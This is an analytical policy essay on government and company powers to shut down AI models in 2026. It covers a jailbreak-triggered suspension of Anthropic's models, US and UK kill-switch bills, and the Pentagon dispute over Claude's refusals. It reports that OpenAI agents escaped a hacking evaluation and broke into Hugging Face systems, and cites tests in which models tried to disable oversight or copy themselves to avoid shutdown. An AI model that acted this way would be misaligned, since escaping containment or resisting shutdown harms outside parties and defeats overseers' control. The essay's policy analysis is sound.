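| Other Mythos 5 partners | No access | No access | No licence needed, but Anthropic was still arranging wider access with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Barred from both models without a licence | Allowed to use Mythos 5 | Allowed to use both |

The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the day after they ended.

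By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon found. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The order thus gave officials leverage to obtain these broader commitments as well as a repair to one safeguard.

Lutnick kept control when he first relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

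### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's order was an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. BIS had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls their use to control AI models and access to them unprecedented.

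These letters are quick to issue because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this one and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, whose officials might catch a mistake.

Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the second power, but it knows of no precedent for applying it to foreigners of every nationality.

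The larger difficulty is that using Fable 5 remotely may not count as an "export", because the customer never receives the model's weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects one reply Commerce could make, that distillation makes access almost as good as a transfer. The essay compares models with ordinary software. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version programmers write, can count as an export. Giving him the version the computer runs does not, even though he might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the mere possibility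 of distillation should not count either.

The comparison supports the essay's reading of the current rules but understates the practical risk, because Anthropic had already reported large distillation campaigns against Claude. Those campaigns are a good reason for Congress to consider controlling access, but they don't show that it has already done so.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, but the government still claims the power. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now know this. He was referring to companies that don't follow the officially voluntary process, set out in an executive order of 2 June, for showing new models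 to the government before release.

Anthropic does not object to a shutdown power in principle. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

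### Keeping dangerous abilities from adversaries

The government never published a full explanation of the danger, and the letter gave no specific reason. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the jailbreak had reportedly raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

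Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. Its first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June and said that every model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It said Kimi K2.7 could also find the same flaws.

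If those tests are right, the order did not keep this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong commercial interest in the result. But Kessler told Congress only that the government makes independent assessments, and gave no findings that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a worldwide emergency order.

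The order is easier to defend as a precaution against jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from accessing the same abilities. A jailbreak that broadly defeated those safeguards would have given these abilities to anyone with an account. During the 18-day suspension, no customer could look for such a jailbreak.

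Withdrawing the models from everyone was also more effective than enforcing the order as written, because many distillers would have used fraudulent accounts to pass a simple nationality check. While it lasts, a complete shutdown stops them too.

The suspension had little lasting benefit. The new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic could have installed it without withdrawing Fable 5, although the company would have had less reason to hurry. The order could not recall anything users had obtained from the models between 9 and 12 June, and it did not protect the weights from theft.

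It is also unclear whether the shutdown achieved the purpose the official gave Axios. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's progress and the safeguards now in place, but neither is evidence that government systems had become harder to attack. If the shutdown was meant to give defenders more time, it was poorly suited to that aim because it also took Mythos 5 away from them.

### What customers lost

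Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to its Mythos models earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many were using the models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Two days after the shutdown, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders".

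For other businesses, the problem was software that called the models automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every internal tool and sales platform that might send requests to either model. A company could switch to Opus 4.8, but it might first have to test the replacement or check its contracts and industry rules. It also had to consider which of its employees were foreign, which few software buyers normally do.

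The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few companies can have built much around it, and they still had the older models they had used the week before. The same order would have done far more harm if hospitals or banks had relied on the model for a year, so the case is weak evidence of how much harm a sudden shutdown could do at worst.

Foreign customers learned that their access depended on a government they could not vote for. According to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". The approvals of 26 June went to American organisations first.

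Customers can reduce this dependence, but each remedy has a drawback. A second supplier helps if the first one fails, but a second American supplier is subject to the same government. An open-weight model on a customer's own machines is much safer from withdrawal, but it may be less capable, and nobody can withdraw it from attackers either. Any switch that can reliably deny a model to adversaries can also deny it to customers, so in practice customers depend on how far the law restrains whoever uses the switch.

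### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in the year, the American military had objected to depending on Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, set out the history in her *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it considered Claude unsafe for both.

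Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The dispute was therefore first about permitted uses, and only later about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a court filing in which the company said the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them. Once they were deployed, the company said, it could not see how they were used and had no technical ability or "kill switch" to stop them. If this is accurate, the military was better protected against a sudden shutdown than Fable 5's customers were.

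But a supplier can limit a model without switching it off. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the legal sense, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might use such training to block work that the military considered necessary and allowed by its contract. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

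Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin had set aside a parallel designation in August after reaching a similar conclusion. The statute she applied required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas the one applied by the Washington court covered manipulation by "any person".

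The Pentagon's practical concern is reasonable, because a commander can't depend on a model that may refuse an order during an operation. But Anthropic had declared its restrictions in advance and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which everyone in Lin's case agreed the military was free to do. A hidden switch would be much more dangerous than a published restriction, because the customer couldn't plan around it.

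At a meeting in February, Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The company could refuse some of the military's requests, but the government could threaten to compel it and, four months later, in effect closed two of its products to every customer. A buyer that wants to know who can switch off its AI therefore has to consider the powers of the supplier's government as well as the supplier's contract.

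## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival American bills

In June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models under export rules that may not cover remote use of a model. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that deal with shutdowns directly. Their bills differ over who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long, and over whether the theft of a model matters.

### California's SB 1047

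California came close to requiring a shutdown switch two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in 2024 and applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect these models against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled hacking groups that usually work for a state. They would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

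A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any "covered model controlled by a developer", along with any modified versions the developer controlled. A developer doesn't control a stolen copy, so it would not have broken the law by failing to shut one down. For the same reason, developers of open-weight models would not have had to shut down every downloaded copy, which would have been impossible.

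The bill dealt with theft in other ways. Developers had to report stolen weights to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the models their customers ran. That duty might have allowed a stolen copy on rented machines to be shut down, but it applied only to customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than a thief needs to run one.

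Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Distillation partly supports this objection, because it may copy much of a model's ability for far less than $100 million.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Like SB 1047, it uses a training-cost threshold, covering an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.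 Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test counts only income from the particular system, so it may exempt a new model until that model has earned $500 million in a calendar year. Claude Fable 5, for example, was released in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. Officials would probably prefer to count all of a company's large models together. They could settle the question by updating the bill's definitions, which the Department of Homeland Security must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Until they did, a company facing fines of millions of dollars a day would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

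The bill probably doesn't cover some dangerous models, regardless of their revenue. A developer that keeps a model for its own research doesn't offer it to anyone. One that only publishes weights for download may not be providing a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", though a company that ran the same weights as a paid service could be covered. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make their weights available. It could therefore try to include open-weight models, but it would then face the difficulty that SB 1047 avoided.

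### What the companies would have to build

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the system's inference.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. SB 1047's shutdown requirement expressly included training, but a company covered by the Act could argue that it may keep training a model after shutting down its service.

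Suspending accounts is the most useful of the four against misuse. The company must be able to suspend an account that it or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as risking a serious incident, breaking the law or violating the terms of service. Suspending a "use pattern" might also help against networks of accounts run by distillers.

The department must also consider requiring milder measures for use when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the system, give it fewer chips, disable one of its capabilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is the most practical option for a business that depends on the model, provided that version doesn't have the same fault. The department must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it doesn't have to adopt any of these measures.

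The bill's technical requirement would change little for companies that run hosted models. In June, with no such law in place, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in less than seven hours. The bill would mainly oblige companies to keep this ability as their systems grow more complicated, and give the government a clear power to make them use it.

Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't require companies to protect model weights from theft. It also doesn't require them to monitor their models, so a company could have an effective switch but no reliable way of knowing when to use it.

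Enforcement has a weakness too. A company escapes liability for a violation caused by a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it might also let a company escape a fine when its switch failed during an emergency.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary acts through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of which exclude events during structured testing:

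- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from the means of monitoring it or shutting it down.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

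The bill gives examples of losing control: a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, undermines the means of monitoring it, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill's text is narrower because an incident must already have happened, but also broader because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. An AI agent that hid a trivial mistake from a monitoring program could technically meet the definition. The order would still have to be proportionate, so hiding such a mistake shouldn't lead to a full shutdown.

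The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law in June. The bill's wording makes this doubtful, because the June dispute was about a jailbreak, and nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model resisting its operators. To issue an order under the bill, the Secretary would have had to argue that a model pursued an unintended goal when it answered a forbidden request.

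A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the system's weights and telemetry (records of how it ran), tell users how the order may affect them and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and the company restart the service later. The weights are still worth stealing while the service is off, so the company can't relax its security.

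The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a temporary measure could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

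Violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if they involve an emergency order. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and could pay the fine for months. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

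### A criminal customer, a thief and a disobedient model

Suppose a criminal opens an account with a hosted model and gets it to help him break into hospitals. The developer can suspend the account, and the bill would require it to keep that ability. But the developer would not have to act unless the Secretary issued an order.

It is unclear whether the Secretary could do so. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it in the ordinary sense. But the bill's test depends on what the developer or "operator" intended, and it seems to treat operators and users as different people. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the model pursued a goal its developer never intended, which would make almost any serious jailbreak a covered incident. The narrower reading fits the phrase "loss of control" better. If Congress wants the power to cover criminal misuse, it should add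 misuse to the list, because a vague trigger would leave officials and companies unsure during an emergency whether the power applies.

The bill's listed incidents do not include the theft of model weights by people. The nearest is an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which does not cover a bribed engineer who copies them to a portable drive. If a thief copied the weights and ran them on his own machines abroad, the bill would not even require the developer to report the theft.

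If the thief's copy later caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary might well find that a covered incident had occurred, because the developer hadn't intended the damage. The order would then go to the developer, who can't switch off a copy on someone else's machines. The developer could only stop its own service, which would harm its customers without affecting the thief. The thief would almost certainly fall outside the law, since he is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue from the model. The bill lets the Secretary investigate abroad where other laws allow it. An investigation might locate the copy, but the bill gives no power to seize the machines or cut off their electricity.

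The bill is much better suited to the remaining case, in which an AI agent disobeys its instructions. Suppose an electricity company uses an agent from a covered developer, and the agent changes settings it was told to leave alone, then hides the changes from a monitoring program. This meets the definition of a covered incident in at least two ways, even if nobody loses power. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend the agent, and the company could go back to an older system or its own engineers. The sponsors are mainly addressing this kind of disobedience, and their supporters cite controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown.

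### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident most often cited in favour of the bill happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's AI agents left the test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

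By then the attack had been over for a week. No official could have ordered the right company to stop it, because nobody knew at the time which company's models were responsible. The same problem would arise if a criminal used a hosted model to attack someone. The victim would see hostile traffic and the developer would see requests to its model, but neither would know which account to close until somebody connected the two. A legal reporting deadline wouldn't necessarily help. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August.

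Two other House members, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which might shorten this delay. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Agents with reliable identification would be easier to trace, though a thief or a careful criminal would presumably remove it.

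It is also uncertain whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. If the exclusion covers everything that follows from a test, the bill would not have applied.

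The better reading is that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. Congress has good reason to exclude simulated attacks, because developers who had to report every worrying result might test less. That reason does not apply once a real company has been hacked. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the evaluation was still running.

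The second obstacle is that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Lieu's office attributes the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so an order might not cover it even if the testing exclusion didn't apply. The sponsors could fix both problems by stating that the law applies whenever a developer's system affects outsiders without their consent, whether or not it is for sale.

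The published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Lieu and Moran had therefore written most of the bill by then, although the attack is sometimes treated as its origin. This may explain why the bill fits the Hugging Face incident so poorly despite being promoted as a response to it.

### Leaving the decision to companies

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require developers who sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a way to shut them down. The companies would decide when to use it. Anews, citing The Hill, reports that Kennedy stressed that the federal government would not control the switch.

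His approach is faster. A developer's engineers can see what a model is doing and stop it within minutes, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to establish what happened and consult two other officials. His approach also denies the government a power it might abuse. But the developer would lose money from a shutdown, so it has a reason to wait.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them, and later paused other work at considerable cost, so a government order would have added little. But in June, a law that left the decision to companies would have let Anthropic keep selling Fable 5 despite the government's objections. That might have been the right outcome if the company's account of the jailbreak was accurate.

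Kennedy tried to pass his bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual debate but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Kennedy had expected little help from his fellow Republicans. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act.

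### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a much larger system of oversight. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place heavier duties on companies with higher revenue and AI spending. The largest companies, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire independent inspectors licensed by the Commerce Department.

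Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion would also have to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights. The department would have to issue minimum requirements for these plans and could make them stricter over time, but the bill doesn't set a security level like RAND's.

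The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also be helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, or evading control. The definition therefore covers criminal misuse if the danger is great enough.

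| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Must developers build a switch? | Yes | No express requirement |
| When an order is possible | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Theft of weights | Not a listed incident | Developer must report it within 72 hours |
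| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final; renewal of a final order needs a fresh finding |
| Highest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; criminal penalties for wilful violations |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes stronger protection against abuse than the rival bill offers. The Secretary must state the conditions for lifting an order and lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed. If the company demands a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. These limits would make an open-ended suspension difficult while still letting the government act before anyone is hurt.

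Commerce could also tie an order to particular safeguards. If a developer stored a dangerous model so badly that a theft seemed imminent, the Secretary might forbid its use until the company improved its security. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, although an order can restrict only its development, deployment or internal use. Such an order is one of the few ways a government shutdown power could help prevent a theft. It might work poorly, because stopping the service does not remove the weights from a badly protected server.

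The FRONTIER Act can't stop a thief who works alone from using stolen weights either, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. The report to the Commerce Department would at least warn the government that someone had the model and give it time to look for the copy.

The Act would probably have led to an earlier report of an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It covers internal use, and its provision on loss of control has no exception for testing. OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report, instead of 4 August. An emergency order would have been less likely, since nothing in the public accounts suggests an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

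Congress would have trouble passing both House bills as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which any federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received an emergency order from Homeland Security could therefore argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it, and the courts might take weeks to decide.

### Objections to a government switch

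Paul mainly complained that Congress was moving too fast. He wanted it to hear from people in the industry before imposing rules on the whole economy. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anews. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee on the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considered his bill imperfect but necessary.

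The worry about doctors applies less to Lieu and Moran's bill, because few medical companies earn $500 million from a system built on a leading model. But the bill covers companies that operate a system incorporating a covered model, so a hospital software supplier that did earn that much could have to maintain its own switch even if it had bought the AI from someone else. The switch could be useful if the software went wrong, but a hospital would need a backup before anyone turned the software off.

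Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that officials are very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The week it took to trace the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. The objection is weaker for a danger that continues for weeks, such as a criminal group that keeps using the same model, because officials have time to identify it and an order can prevent further harm.

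Thierer also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Any standard carries this risk, but companies can hardly compete on the reliability of their switches today, because outsiders can't test them. The bill would let Homeland Security inspect a company after the company had carried out an emergency order. Requiring regular drills with published results would do more to encourage competition.

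His remaining objections concern foreign rivals and abuse of power. He thinks the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that customers will trust a company more if it can stop its own agents. Beall is probably right about hospitals and banks that want to know someone can halt a faulty system. Foreign customers may see it differently, because the law would let an American official take the system away from them.

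On abuse, Thierer calls a government switch over communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" and believes it raises constitutional free speech problems. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an emergency internet switch, which failed partly because critics feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Lieu and Moran's design reduces the danger of a single point of failure because the government would send an order to the company, whose own staff would carry it out. A hacker who broke into Homeland Security could not turn off a model directly, but could still try to forge an order. The bill sets no rules for authenticating orders and no security standard for the companies' switches.

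Lieu responds to concerns about government power by saying that his bill gives the government "clear authority and process". The process is clearer than the one used in June, when Commerce sent a private letter under export law. But the bill lacks the time limits and burden of proof that the FRONTIER Act would impose, so a company that disagreed with the Secretary would have little protection in the first few weeks.

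Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill names the official who can issue an order but is much less clear about what "shut down" includes. Its definition of losing control could cover anything from a serious attack to a harmless mistake.

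Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to focusing on a switch and would rather make monitoring mandatory. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes his argument that AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Better monitoring would have helped more than a new switch in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but didn't know what they had done. The sponsors could accept this point and keep their bill by adding a duty to monitor covered systems.

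Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The result suggests that the technical requirement is popular, but it doesn't show whether voters would give the power to a company, the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bills disagree on who should hold it.

The most workable arrangement would combine parts of all three bills. Developers should have to stop a dangerous system at once, because they know the most about it and can act fastest. If they don't, the government should be able to order them to stop it, under the FRONTIER Act's time limits. The government should also learn of stolen weights within hours, because a shutdown order won't stop a stolen copy and the search for it has to begin as soon as possible.

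### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass it before January. If that fails, he will be in a stronger position to revive it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Moran will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen members that plans to write and promote AI bills.

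The FRONTIER Act is also in the House, but its sponsors may be splitting over its limits on state laws. The original version would stop states from imposing new rules on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Lieu rejects any federal law that prevents states from going further. Trahan has proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats would find the bill easier to support without him, but it would be harder to present as bipartisan.

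Kennedy's bill has not advanced since Paul objected to it in September. The Senate could still pass it through the normal process, where a single senator can't block it so easily, but the Republicans will no longer control the agenda.

President Trump is the largest obstacle to these bills. Giella recalls that Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Several of the bills have Republican sponsors, but nothing yet suggests support on that scale.

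In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would include. The leading proposals included a shutdown requirement, independent testing and compulsory incident reports. Trump might accept a narrow law that only required companies to keep a working switch, since it would cost them little and give officials no new power over them. He would probably be less willing to accept a law that let a cabinet secretary shut down a leading American model, even though his own administration did something very similar in June.

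## Shutting down a data centre: the British amendment and the limits of cutting power

The American bills mostly address the companies that develop or sell AI models. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in 2026 that a minister should be able to order a whole data centre to shut down. This might stop a model that its developer no longer controls, such as a stolen copy on rented servers, if officials knew which building it was in.

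### What the British amendment would have allowed

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal, which the campaign group worked on with Sobel. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They wanted to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting important computer systems. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

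The clause would have let the government make regulations giving a cabinet minister, the Secretary of State, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system inside it. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system.
2. An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means".
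3. The compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The second condition covers criminal use of AI as well as rogue AI. It would apply to an agent that attacked hospitals against its owner's wishes or on a gang's instructions. The minister could act before anyone died, but not while an attack was still being prepared, because the first condition requires an existing compromise.

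Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, give the minister a secure communication channel and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could have reopened only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would have been an offence.

The exercises might have been the most useful part, because few organisations practise even a much smaller shutdown. According to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent it had predicted.

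The secure channel guards against forged shutdown orders, a danger that the AI Kill Switch Act does not address. MPs were already worried about hostile switches. In the June debate on the bill, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A signal that could shut down London's data centres would be a more valuable target for attackers than a switch in a bus.

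The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, give reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The clause would also have let companies apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the order, or award compensation. The clause did not specify who could receive compensation, so a hospital that lost its servers wouldn't have known in advance whether it could claim.

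### Gaps in the wording

The right to go to court applied only when the minister used enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning off systems, against an operator suspected of an offence. The clause did not mention the High Court in connection with an ordinary shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed immediately might have had to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging ministers' decisions.

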